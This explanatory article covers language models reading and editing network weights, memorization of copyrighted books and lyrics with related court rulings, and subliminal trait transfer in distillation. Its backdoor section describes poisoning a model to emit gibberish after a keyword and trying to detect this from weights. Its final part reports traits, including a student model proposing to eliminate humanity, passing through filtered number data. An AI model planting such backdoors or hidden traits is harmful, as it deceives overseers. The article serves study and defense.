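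Astra's network for Breakout uses a more elaborate version of this idea. It has 600 inputs, two hidden layers of 32 neurons and six outputs, for a total of 20,486 weights, but Astra gave only 815 of them nonzero values. Two neurons compute which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle to that column, and the network makes no use of the bricks.

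The network in the MIT post scored 517 points. Goworek and colleagues obtained three new networks from Astra, which scored 514, 550 and 307. In the MIT experiments, an ordinary network of the same shape scored 25 after 500 million steps of trial-and-error training. That comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage, since another study reports about 679 for a well-tuned version of the same training method, although its setup may differ.

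Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write networks for a mirrored Breakout and an upside-down one. These averaged 515 points on the games they were written for. The network for ordinary Breakout scored almost nothing on either, so Astra wasn't simply recalling a network it had seen.

The researchers then gave the Breakout network to Opus 5.5 and, separately, to Astra, along with the game's rules and source code, to see whether either could turn the weights back into a program. Both could analyze the weights with Python but were told not to run the network. Each wrote a short Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Opus finished in about six minutes. When given no information about the game, the two models still wrote programs that reproduced the network's outputs, and worked out that the inputs formed a 10 × 10 grid.

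Astra read all of the network's weights and explained them completely, which Nanda and colleagues did not manage in half a year of work on how a language model recalls which sports athletes play. But the network Astra read was built from a rule, and nearly all of its weights are zero. A network that learned Breakout through training has almost no zero weights, and its typical weight has a magnitude of only 0.08.

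Comparing networks with ordinary programs by the same models supports the idea that the models first devise a rule and then translate it. These are average scores in Breakout:

| Model and release in 2026 | Python program | Network weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 79 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 580 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | 626 | 112 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 696 | 457 |

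Opus 5 already had a good strategy but couldn't express it in weights. Opus 5.5's average is low partly because two of its three attempts ran out of space before it wrote any weights, so they count as zero. Its one finished network scored 336.

Astra is worse at writing weights for tasks with no obvious rule. Goworek and colleagues asked it to write a network that recognizes handwritten digits, without showing it any images. Its three attempts averaged 49.6% accuracy. Matching each image to the most similar average digit gets 82% right, and ordinary training of the same network reaches 96.7%.

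*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) provides a harder test with 20 unpublished games, which no model could have memorized. Each model read a game's source code, wrote all 57,289 weights for a network with a fixed layout, and had a few chances to improve them after feedback. On levels Astra had not seen, its networks succeeded in 56% of attempts, while its Python programs succeeded in all of them. When Astra could also design the layout, its networks' success rate rose to 90%. In the networks that the four best models designed themselves, 93% of the weights were zero, and most of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two.

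Lehmann also shows how different these networks are from trained ones. Adding random noise one ten-millionth the typical size of the weights cut the success rate in a group of written networks from 51% to 31%. A first round of ordinary training cut it to 4%, so having a model write a rough network and then refining it through training did not work here.

### Stopping a loop in Qwen

The most widely reported result in the MIT post concerned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small but real language model with about 800 million weights. It often got stuck repeating the same reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, according to *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026), a Russian news report.

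Astra read Qwen's answers to practice problems, examined Qwen's weights with Python, and traced the repetition to a particular direction in layers 15 and 19. It then changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total, to correct the problem. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that the successful session took about 20.3 hours, during which Astra tested its ideas on math problems. Like a ROME edit, the change targeted a small part of the model, but Astra chose it by investigating and testing, without calculating gradients.

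| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, correct | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| MATH-500, answers that hit the limit | 93% | 33.1% |
| GSM8K (school math), correct | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions), correct | 21% | 62.3% |

Astra raised Qwen's mathematics score by reducing endless loops, not by teaching it mathematics. Before the edit, only about 7% of answers ended before the limit, so Qwen could hardly have scored much above 8%. Afterwards, about 67% did, and the score rose with them. The 99.98% of the weights that Astra left unchanged already held the knowledge needed to solve these problems, but the loops had kept Qwen from reaching an answer. Qwen also improved on a test of following instructions, which fits this explanation because an endless loop ruins an answer on any subject. Another critic, Curtis Pyke, found that the gain shrinks sharply under other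 settings for how the model picks its next token.

Astra also tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a smaller model from Google, and the result supports the same conclusion. Gemma rarely looped, and Astra could not significantly improve Gemma's math. Gemma's mistakes in arithmetic and algebra did not come from a single fault that a small edit could remove.

It would be useful to know in advance whether a model has a blocked skill, like Qwen, or lacks the skill, like Gemma. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) includes this problem among its 42 tasks, which are scored from 0 to 1. On the tasks that mix impossible edits with merely difficult ones, three Claude models scored about 0.5, no better than guessing, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.26. Opus 5.5 did much better at reading networks (0.74) and writing them (0.83) than at repairing them (0.40).

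Four of the repair tasks involved reasoning loops like Qwen's. Opus 5.5 made some progress on three of them and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on one, while the other two models tested scored zero. Marasini and colleagues did not test Astra. They also scored runs as zero if an automated audit flagged them for possible cheating, so some scores may be too low. Still, Astra's repair of Qwen looks more like an impressive single success than something language models can now do routinely.

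### Looking for a poisoned model

The MIT post proposes that models could find hidden problems in other models without running them. This would be especially valuable for finding backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it receives a secret trigger, so tests and activation readings can miss the backdoor unless the input happens to contain the trigger.

Goworek and colleagues tested the proposal, which Takehi and colleagues had not done. They trained two language models with 190 million weights each and poisoned one so that it would write gibberish after a particular keyword. They told Astra that one of the models was poisoned and let it open the weights as text files, but not run code. Astra also had to pick the malicious adapter (a small set of added weights that changes a model's behavior) from pairs in which the other was harmless.

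| What Astra had to find | Correct |
|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 |
| Model poisoned by extra training at the end | 7 of 10 |
| Adapter that makes a model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 |
| Adapter with a backdoor, high reasoning effort | 13 of 32 |
| Adapter with a backdoor, extra-high reasoning effort | 17 of 32 |

The first result is clearly better than chance. The second is weak evidence, because guessing would get at least seven out of ten right about 17% of the time. Guessing would get 23 or more out of 32 right only about 1% of the time. The results for adapters with a backdoor are what one would expect from guessing.

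Astra never identified a trigger or described what a malicious model or adapter did, even when it picked the right one. In the model poisoned throughout its training, it correctly noticed that some rare tokens had trained embeddings, while the same tokens looked untouched in the clean model. Astra took these tokens for the trigger, but they had probably come from the gibberish that the model learned to produce. For the model poisoned at the end of training, it usually concluded, also wrongly, that someone had trained the model to stop early.

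A model trained specifically to read weights may do better. One obstacle, noted in iter.ca's informal post *weight oracles notes*, is that nobody has a large collection of fully understood networks to train it on. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) solve this by generating about 4,400 tiny transformers, many with deliberate but harmless defects such as neurons that never activate. They then trained a language model with 3 billion weights to answer questions about those defects. The language model receives each row of a tiny transformer's weights as a vector in place of a word.

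None of the networks used to train the oracle had a backdoor. When the oracle examined 50 clean networks and 50 with a common type of backdoor, it scored 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a mixture of four types, including some that the researchers designed to be hard to detect, it scored 0.81. A simple statistic matched the oracle on the type it was suited to but fell to about chance on two others.

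However, these networks have only about 2,000 weights. When the oracle caught 94% of the backdoors, it also flagged 20% of clean networks. If one network in 100 had a backdoor, only about one in 22 flagged networks would have one. Kabra and colleagues point out that the oracle detects statistical signs that often accompany a backdoor, not the backdoor's mechanism.

An earlier stage of the same project shows how a test of weight reading can mislead. The researchers trained the language model to calculate what part of a small network would output, but its accuracy stalled at 45%. They then discovered that a method using only the input, without the weights, could score 45.1%, and that the model had learned this shortcut. It reached 99% only after they split the calculation into five steps and let ordinary code do the operations between them.

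### Optimists and skeptics

The best evidence for optimism came by accident. In an early version of the Whac-A-Mole experiment, an undertrained network used only six of the nine holes. Astra identified exactly those six, though it could not have seen this network before or worked out which holes were missing from a game it knew. Models are also getting better at this quickly. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks, while Opus 5 got 28 of 29 networks right eight months later.

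Writing weights does not always require a known rule, either. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables* (Garrido Merchán, 2026) gave a language model small tables of data and asked it to write, without running code, networks that predict one column from the others. On two artificial problems that no simple linear formula could solve, the written networks beat every method fitted to the data, including ordinary training of the same network. The model failed on two others, where the pattern depended on combinations of columns it had not examined.

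Skeptics can reply that nobody has yet read much from the weights of an ordinary language model in this way. The clearest successes involved either networks that language models had written or trained networks whose inputs had labels. The vector that passes through a language model has no labeled cells, so the method that reveals Breakout's paddle would not reveal where the model stores a fact about the Eiffel Tower. Fazl Barez of Oxford told the Hindustan Times that Astra probably has its abilities only because it learned from people's earlier experiments. Consistent with this view, the MIT post describes Astra multiplying weight matrices together to find attention heads that copy earlier text, a method that Elhage and colleagues had published in 2021.

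This needn't make the results less useful. Neel Nanda regards Astra's work as surprisingly good traditional interpretability research, and a model that can do such research can save people a great deal of time even without special insight into weights. But the skeptics have the better case on whether Astra can understand a language model by looking at its weights, because Astra's best result on a language model, the repair of Qwen, relied on code and on watching Qwen run.

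Ahmed suggests two experiments to help settle how much of the limit is arithmetic. One is to give a model a network and a specific input, and ask for the exact output, which it could not get by recognizing a famous dataset. The other is to give it Python and a network trained on unfamiliar pictures. If it then traces the green feature to satellite images of trees instead of a frog, arithmetic was limiting it more than its understanding of weights was.

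## Song lyrics and a novel: whether weights contain a copy

Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, can write out nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the first few words of chapter one. But someone who opened its weight file would not find any sentences from the book.

Whether the book is in the weights matters legally because copyright owners can object when others make or distribute copies without permission. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich gave seemingly opposite answers within a week of each other.

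### Scoring a passage

The usual test for memorization gives a model the beginning of a training passage and checks whether it continues word for word. The result is a yes or a no. But a model normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed, so the same prompt can lead to the right continuation once and to a different one the next time. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculated how likely the right continuation is. They took 100 tokens from a book, used the first 50 as the prompt, and multiplied the probabilities that the model gives to each of the next 50:

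$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} P(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

Here $z_t$ is the token at position $t$. The researchers ran the model once on the real passage and read off the probability it gave to each next token, so they didn't have to generate any text.

The product shrinks quickly. If every token has a probability of 0.986, the chance of getting all 50 right is $0.986^{50}$, or about 49%. At 0.9 per token, it falls to $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if $p$ is at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 0.87 per token.

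To test whether one success in 1,000 attempts indicates memorization, the researchers ran Llama 3.1 70B on a novel published in 2025, after the model's training had ended. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, the most predictable of about 62,000 passages had a probability of roughly $10^{-16}$, even with up to 800 tokens of the novel as a prompt. That is an average probability of about 0.5 per token.

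In a second check, they gave a book of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates to Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. A good command of English is evidently not enough to pass the threshold, since Phi 4 passed it in only four short stretches, where Coates quotes widely copied texts such as the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama.

The researchers covered a whole book by moving the 100-token window forward ten characters at a time, which gives about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. They then calculated the share of the book's text, measured in characters, that lies in at least one extracted passage.

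### Which books come out

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated on file-sharing networks. Most models reproduced almost nothing from most of the books. The table shows, for three models, how much of two books lies in passages that the model reproduces with at least a given probability. All three models had both books in their training data.

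| Model | Book | 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

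Richard Kadrey sued Meta over its use of his books, but Llama has memorized hardly any of his novel *Sandman Slim*. On passages picked at random from Books3, the extraction rate for Llama 3.1 70B was only about 0.6%. A defendant could quote that rate truthfully, but it would badly mislead people about George Orwell's *1984*, which the model has memorized almost in full.

Models of similar size also differ in how much of a book they memorize. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B covers 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, compared with 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B. Popular books tend to score higher, probably because other websites and books repeat parts of them. Nobody fully understands why a model memorizes one text and not another.

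These scores come from prompting the model with 50 tokens at a time, so someone using the method to get a book must already have half the text to obtain the other half. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried a more direct test with Llama 3.1 70B and *Harry Potter*. They gave the model "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue from its own output, using a search for the most probable continuation. They also inserted the chapter headings, because the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, but gave no other help. The result matched the 304-page book with a similarity of 0.992, where 1 means identical. Most of the differences were in formatting, such as spacing and capital letters. The researchers call this an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

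### Lyrics in Munich

GEMA, the German society that licenses music on behalf of songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine popular songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics almost word for word when a user simply asked for a song's lyrics by title. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics in training.

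OpenAI argued that its models reflect statistical patterns in the whole dataset and don't store any particular text. According to BananaIP's *When Chatbots Sing Songs AI Outputs and Copyright Liability*, OpenAI added that a model only produces probabilities, and that a separate step turns them into words, with some randomness and in response to the user's prompt. OpenAI also wanted GEMA to identify the parts of the model that held the lyrics.

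The Munich Regional Court rejected these arguments on 11 November 2025. It held that a copy of a work can take any technical form, including numerical probabilities. The songs had been in the training data, and simple requests produced lyrics too long and complex to match by coincidence. The court therefore concluded that the model contained the songs and that GEMA did not have to show where. Some answers included invented lines, mostly at the beginning or end, but the songs were still recognizable.

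The court therefore found two kinds of reproduction, one in the model and one in the chatbot's answers. An exception in EU law allows people to copy works for text and data mining, which means analyzing them automatically. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, explains that the court applied the exception to the copies OpenAI made while preparing its training data, but not to the training itself. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich*, this was because permanently memorizing lyrics in a model goes beyond analyzing them. GEMA won an injunction and damages but, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), lost one claim about altered lyrics that ChatGPT had attributed to the real authors.

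### Photographs in London

The picture agency Getty Images accused Stability AI of taking 12 million images from its website to train Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. Getty had dropped most of its copyright case by the time the High Court ruled on 4 November 2025. It dropped its claim about training because British copyright law covers only what happens in the UK, and witnesses testified that Stability had done all the training on servers abroad. It also dropped its claim about the generated images after Stability agreed to block the prompts in question, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*.

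Getty's remaining claim was about imports. UK law forbids dealing in an "infringing copy", which includes an imported article whose making in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article because Stability had copied photographs to train it. But Getty conceded that the model has never stored the photographs (Taylor Wessing, 2026).

Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an article can be intangible, so a file of weights could in principle be an infringing copy. But she held that, to infringe, the file must itself be a copy, and that copying during its production isn't enough. Wiggin (2025) quotes her as writing that "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" and that its weights are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

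| | GEMA v OpenAI | Getty v Stability AI |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Lyrics of nine songs | Photographs |
| Legal question about the model | Is memorization a reproduction? | Is the model an imported infringing copy? |
| Did the parties dispute storage? | Yes | No, Getty conceded that there was none |
| Evidence from outputs | Court compared them with the lyrics | Getty dropped this claim |
| Ruling | The model contains the lyrics | The model contains no copy |

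The rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court had to decide whether the model stored the lyrics, and it inferred the answer from the model's output. In London, nobody argued that the weights contained the photographs, so the judge had no reason to look for signs of memorization. Both courts could be right about the models they considered, because memorization varies. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, has memorized *Harry Potter* but not *Sandman Slim*. Under Justice Smith's reasoning, a model that did store a copy might well count as an infringing copy itself.

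Her description of the weights is harder to defend as a general account of how models work, because even Stable Diffusion reproduced something specific, Getty's watermark. Castanet's *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images* reports that Getty won a small part of its trademark claim because the watermark appeared on some of the generated images. A watermark appears in the training pictures far more often than most individual photographs do, so the model may have learned it for the same reason that Phi 4 learned passages from the Bible.

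### Appeals and later rulings

OpenAI appealed. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reports the company's claim that the judges misunderstood how models work and that models keep no copies someone could simply retrieve. The case was still pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich in September 2026, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

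Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025. Tobitt (2025) reports in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’* that the judge said the legal question had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". The case reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The judges have to decide whether something can be an infringing copy even if it never contained a copy, which they can do without deciding what weights store.

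The Munich court also applied its reasoning to music. GEMA had sued Suno, an American company whose system generates songs, over six works including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". DATEV's *Urteil-GEMA-gegen-SUNO* reports that GEMA entered the original lyrics, the title and a style of music, but gave no instructions about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. Suno said that its weights represent learned patterns and contain none of the training data. On 31 July 2026, the court again found a reproduction in the model. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which compresses a picture or a recording and loses some detail. This ruling was not final either when Rhein-Zeitung's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* covered it.

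The first case about generative AI at the EU's highest court may not settle the matter. In *Like Company v Google*, a publisher complains about answers from Google's chatbot. Advocate General Szpunar gave the court a non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026. Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026) explains that Szpunar called the questions about training hypothetical because there was no evidence that Google had trained its model on the publisher's articles. Szpunar added that the exception for text and data mining would in principle cover training, provided that the developer had lawful access and the owner had not reserved the rights.

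In India, the Delhi High Court refused on 24 July 2026 to restrict OpenAI while a news agency's lawsuit continues. Remfry & Sagar's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026) notes that the judgment describes a model as learning statistical relationships and not ordinarily retrieving its training documents. That is close to OpenAI's account, but the court has not yet fully decided the case.

American courts have mostly considered whether training is fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Two trial judges found in 2025 that it can be. A federal appeals court ruled in 2026 against ROSS, a company that had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's material, but the court expressly distinguished generative AI, according to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026). The main cases against OpenAI are still pending.

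Cooper and colleagues think Llama 3.1 70B could legally be a derivative work of *Harry Potter*, although American courts have so far been unreceptive to such arguments. If it is, every download of the model could count as distributing the book, unless fair use protects it. But they think class actions on behalf of all authors would be unsuitable, since the extent of memorization has to be measured book by book.

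### Compressed storage or learned statistics

The lawsuits involve a technical disagreement about whether a model's weights contain the texts it has memorized. One view is that the weights hold a memorized text in compressed form and the prompt retrieves it. The other is that the weights hold only statistics about which tokens follow which, and the model generates the text anew each time. The second view is correct about the mechanism, since a transformer only computes probabilities, but this doesn't show that the text is absent. A JPEG file stores numbers from which a program calculates approximate colored dots, not a list of the dots themselves, and people still say that the picture is in the file.

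By the measure that Morris and colleagues used, $-\log_2 p$, a passage with a probability of one half takes one bit to encode, given the 50 tokens before it, and a passage at the 0.1% threshold takes about ten. Even the most predictable passage in the novel from 2025 took about 50 bits. The model could use its knowledge of English in both cases, so most of the difference must come from what the weights retained of the memorized book. Cooper and James Grimmelmann made the same point about memorized text in earlier work, writing, "There is nowhere else it could be."

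This is also why the Munich court was right to consider it important that the prompts were simple. When a chatbot repeats text that a user pasted in, the output proves nothing about the weights, but a song's title contains almost none of its lyrics. In the Suno case, the prompts contained the lyrics but not the music, which was the subject of the lawsuit.

Nothing about the English language determines what happens in the twelfth chapter of a novel, so a model can reproduce the chapter's words only if it has learned from that novel or from other texts that quote it. Statistics alone would explain the output if the text followed from a general rule, as the digits of $2^{100}$ do.

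The statistical view better explains why memorization is so uneven. A program that compressed its training data would keep every book, or at least follow a rule about which to drop. Training instead adjusts the same weights for every text, and a model can store only a few bits per weight, far too few to hold all its training data. Passages that appear often influence the weights more. This fits the high scores for popular books, and the fact that some models reproduce a book's famous quotations but little else from it. It also explains OpenAI's complaint that nobody can point to the lyrics, since the weights that help produce them also help produce other text.

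With 50-token prompts, Llama 3.1 70B covers about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, but with 800 tokens it covers nearly 80%. This fits both the storage view, on which a longer prompt retrieves more of the stored text, and the statistical view, on which more context makes the prediction more certain. But 800 tokens of the 2025 novel did not help the model at all, so the extra context must make available something the weights already held, rather than supply the missing words itself. Testing *Beloved* only with short prompts would greatly underestimate how much of it the weights contain.

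The comparison with a JPEG has limits. Each JPEG file holds one picture, and the program that opens it contains nothing about that picture. In a language model, the weights serve as both the file and the program. A person can delete one picture and keep the others, but no separate part of Llama contains only *Harry Potter*. This matters if a court orders a company to remove a work. Cooper and colleagues point out that American courts have ordered the destruction of bootleg DVDs and could do the same with a model, which would also destroy everything else the model can do.

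For texts that a model has memorized as thoroughly as Llama has *Harry Potter*, "stored" is the more accurate word. The weights supply nearly all the information, and the key is short enough for anyone to guess, unlike the key to an encrypted message. The word fits less well for passages near the 0.1% threshold, because a user might need 1,000 attempts to get the right 50 tokens, and nothing would mark which version was right. Cooper and colleagues note that better search methods can sometimes find such a passage on the first try, but a reader would still need the book to be sure it was correct.

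## A student model that inherits a liking for owls

Courts in copyright cases consider whether a model contains a copy of someone else's work. People can also copy what a model has learned, in three ways. They can duplicate the weight file. They can train another model, the student, on the outputs of the first, the teacher. Or they can have the model write out its knowledge in a form that a person or a database program can use, such as the triples in GPTKB.

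A copy of a model's file contains everything the model has learned, including facts that no question would bring out, but it works only with the same architecture. Almost any reader can use triples, but they contain only what the model stated. Training a student model seems to fall between the two, though experiments since 2025 have shown that a student can pick up traits from its teacher that nobody can see in the training data.

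### Sharing weights and teaching by example

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compares computers with brains by contrasting copying weights with teaching. Digital machines can perform exactly the same calculation, so thousands of copies of one model can run at once. CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, the abstract of a 2023 talk, explains that these copies can train on different data and then share what they learned by averaging their weight changes.

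Suppose a weight is 0.50 in two copies of a model. One copy trains on chemistry, which raises the weight to 0.54, and the other trains on law, which lowers it to 0.48. The average change is +0.01, so both continue with 0.51. Averaging makes sense here only because the weight has the same role in both copies. If we average two exclusive-or networks that differ only in the order of their neurons, the averaged network outputs −0.5 for the inputs 1 and 0, although each original network outputs 1.

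Brains can't share knowledge this way because no two have the same neurons and connections. Hinton imagines computers with the same limitation, built from low-power analog parts and trained with a method that exploits each device's quirks. In 2022 he called this "mortal computation", because the knowledge dies with the hardware. According to *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023), nobody could copy such a program to millions of devices, but it might use far less energy.

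A younger machine could still learn by mimicking an older one's outputs, much as people teach each other through behavior and language. But Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, calls education "a slow and painful process". A 20-token sentence from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens carries at most 312 bits, while a single averaged update to GPT-2 Small can change 124.4 million numbers.

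### What wrong answers teach

Digital models with different architectures can't average their weights either, so one has to learn from the other's outputs. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) called this distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, and used it to make small models that take less compute to run than the large ones they learn from. They observed that people tend to equate a model's knowledge with its weights, which makes it hard to see how a different model could have the same knowledge. They defined knowledge more abstractly, as the mapping from inputs to outputs. This definition is close to what Budding calls conforming to a rule, since it leaves open how the model gets its answers.

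One of their examples is a photograph of a BMW. Its label says only "BMW", but a good classifier also gives small probabilities to wrong answers, and a garbage truck is a much more likely mistake than a carrot. Suppose the teacher's scores $z_i$ for the three classes are 10, 5 and 0. It turns them into probabilities with

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even.

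| | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Teacher, $T = 1$ | 99.3% | 0.67% | 0.005% |
| Teacher, $T = 5$ | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

The student trains to make this loss small:

$$L = -(1-\lambda)\,T^2 \sum_i p_i \log q_i \;-\; \lambda \log q'_{\text{label}}$$

The first term compares the student's probabilities $q_i$ with the teacher's, both at the high temperature. The second uses $q'_{\text{label}}$, the student's probability for the correct label at a temperature of 1. Hinton and his coauthors got the best results with a small $\lambda$, so the student learns mostly from the teacher. The factor $T^2$ keeps the first term's influence on training from shrinking as the temperature rises.

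Suppose one student gives the same three scores as the teacher, and another swaps the scores for the truck and the carrot. Both give "BMW" a probability of 99.3%, so they match the label equally well. But the sum in the first term, including its minus sign, is 0.155 higher for the student with the swapped scores. Training on the teacher's probabilities therefore corrects a mistake that training on the label would not.

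The researchers tested this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained only on the labels made 146. When the smaller network also learned from the large one's probabilities, it made 74. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they raised the bias of its output for "3", which was much too low. They used the test set to choose the size of this correction, so the figure somewhat overstates the student's accuracy. Still, the student must have learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for pictures of other digits.

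### Owls in lists of numbers

A person can see why this works, because some 8s do look a bit like 3s. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported a case in which the training data has no visible connection to what the student learns. They called it subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the study in April 2026. The main experiment works like this:

1. Instruct the teacher to love owls, then ask it to continue lists of numbers. In an example from Syla and Li's lecture notes, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026), the list is 693, 738, 556, and the teacher adds 347 and 982.
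2. Discard every reply that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
3. Fine-tune the student on the remaining replies. The student is a fresh copy of the model the teacher is based on, and it never receives the instruction about owls.
4. Ask the student for its favorite animal.

Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* reports that a student based on GPT-4.1 chose owls more than 60% of the time. Students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher chose them 12% of the time, so training on numbers alone does not explain the preference. Harmful traits can also pass to a student. When the researchers asked another student what it would do as ruler of the world, it proposed eliminating humanity.

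Cloud and colleagues also shuffled the numbers across all the replies, which kept every number but changed their order and separated them from their prompts. This greatly weakened the effect. The preference generally did not pass from teacher to student when the two were built on different base models.

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical explanation. According to Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, it shows that under suitable conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in the teacher's direction. For one small training step, the argument is short:

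1. Teacher and student start with the same weights. The teacher takes one small step toward preferring owls, which changes its weights by $\Delta$.
2. This also changes its outputs on other prompts, including prompts about numbers. The change is about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ contains the effect of each weight on each output.
3. The student trains to remove the difference between its outputs and the teacher's. If training uses the squared difference, one step changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top} J \Delta$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number.
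4. The dot product of the two changes shows whether they point the same way:

$$\Delta \cdot \eta J^{\top} J \Delta = \eta \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change. It moves partly in the same direction whenever the two models' outputs on a prompt differ, even if the prompt isn't about owls.

A model with two weights shows the effect. Let its owl score be $w_1$ and its number score $w_1 + w_2$, with both weights starting at 0. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises $w_1$ to 1, so its number score becomes 1 too. The student trains only to match that number score. Both weights affect the score equally, so training raises each to 0.5. The student's number score is now 1, and its owl score has also risen to 0.5.

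If the student had different connections, its owl score might be $w_1 - w_2$, and the same training on numbers would leave that score at 0. In a real network, the starting weights determine these connections. Both models start with the same weights, so the argument uses the same $J$ for both.

The argument doesn't establish how large the effect will be. It covers one tiny step with access to the teacher's exact outputs, while a real student takes many steps and learns from numbers the teacher picked at random according to its probabilities. In the owl experiment, the teacher's weights also hadn't changed, only its instruction.

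### Many small biases

Syla and Li explain that an instruction about owls can leave a trace in numbers because it slightly changes the probability of many replies, and these changes add up over a large dataset. Suppose the instruction makes half of the numbers from 0 to 999 10% more likely and the other half 10% less likely. In 10,000 replies of ten numbers each, any one number would appear about 110 or 90 times instead of 100, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But someone who knew which half was favored would count about 55,000 numbers from that half, compared with about 50,000, give or take 160, without the instruction.

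Neither a person looking at the data nor the student has that list, but the student's weights contain the same links between owls and numbers that biased the teacher's replies. Syla and Li therefore describe subliminal learning as strengthening a tendency the student already had, not as sending it new information in code.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites earlier work that found the transfer of a bias from teacher to student depends mostly on "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Leaving these positions out of the training removed most of the effect.

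Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, studied what the student learns. They measured how an instruction such as "You love cats" changes the teacher's residual stream, and averaged the changes into a single vector. When they added this vector to a model without the instruction, the model produced numbers that passed on the preference. When they kept the instruction but removed the vector, the numbers passed on almost none of it.

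Fine-tuning shifted the student's activations in much the same direction as the teacher's vector. Undoing the shift along that direction removed more than half of the student's preference for owls. The student apparently learns to add something like the teacher's vector because this helps it predict the numbers, and the vector also changes the student's favorite animal.

This account also helps predict which animals students will learn to prefer. In Qwen 2.5 7B, adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the model's answers, and students did not learn to prefer these animals from numbers. In general, the more an animal's vector affected the model's answers when added directly, the more strongly students picked up the preference (a correlation of 0.75).

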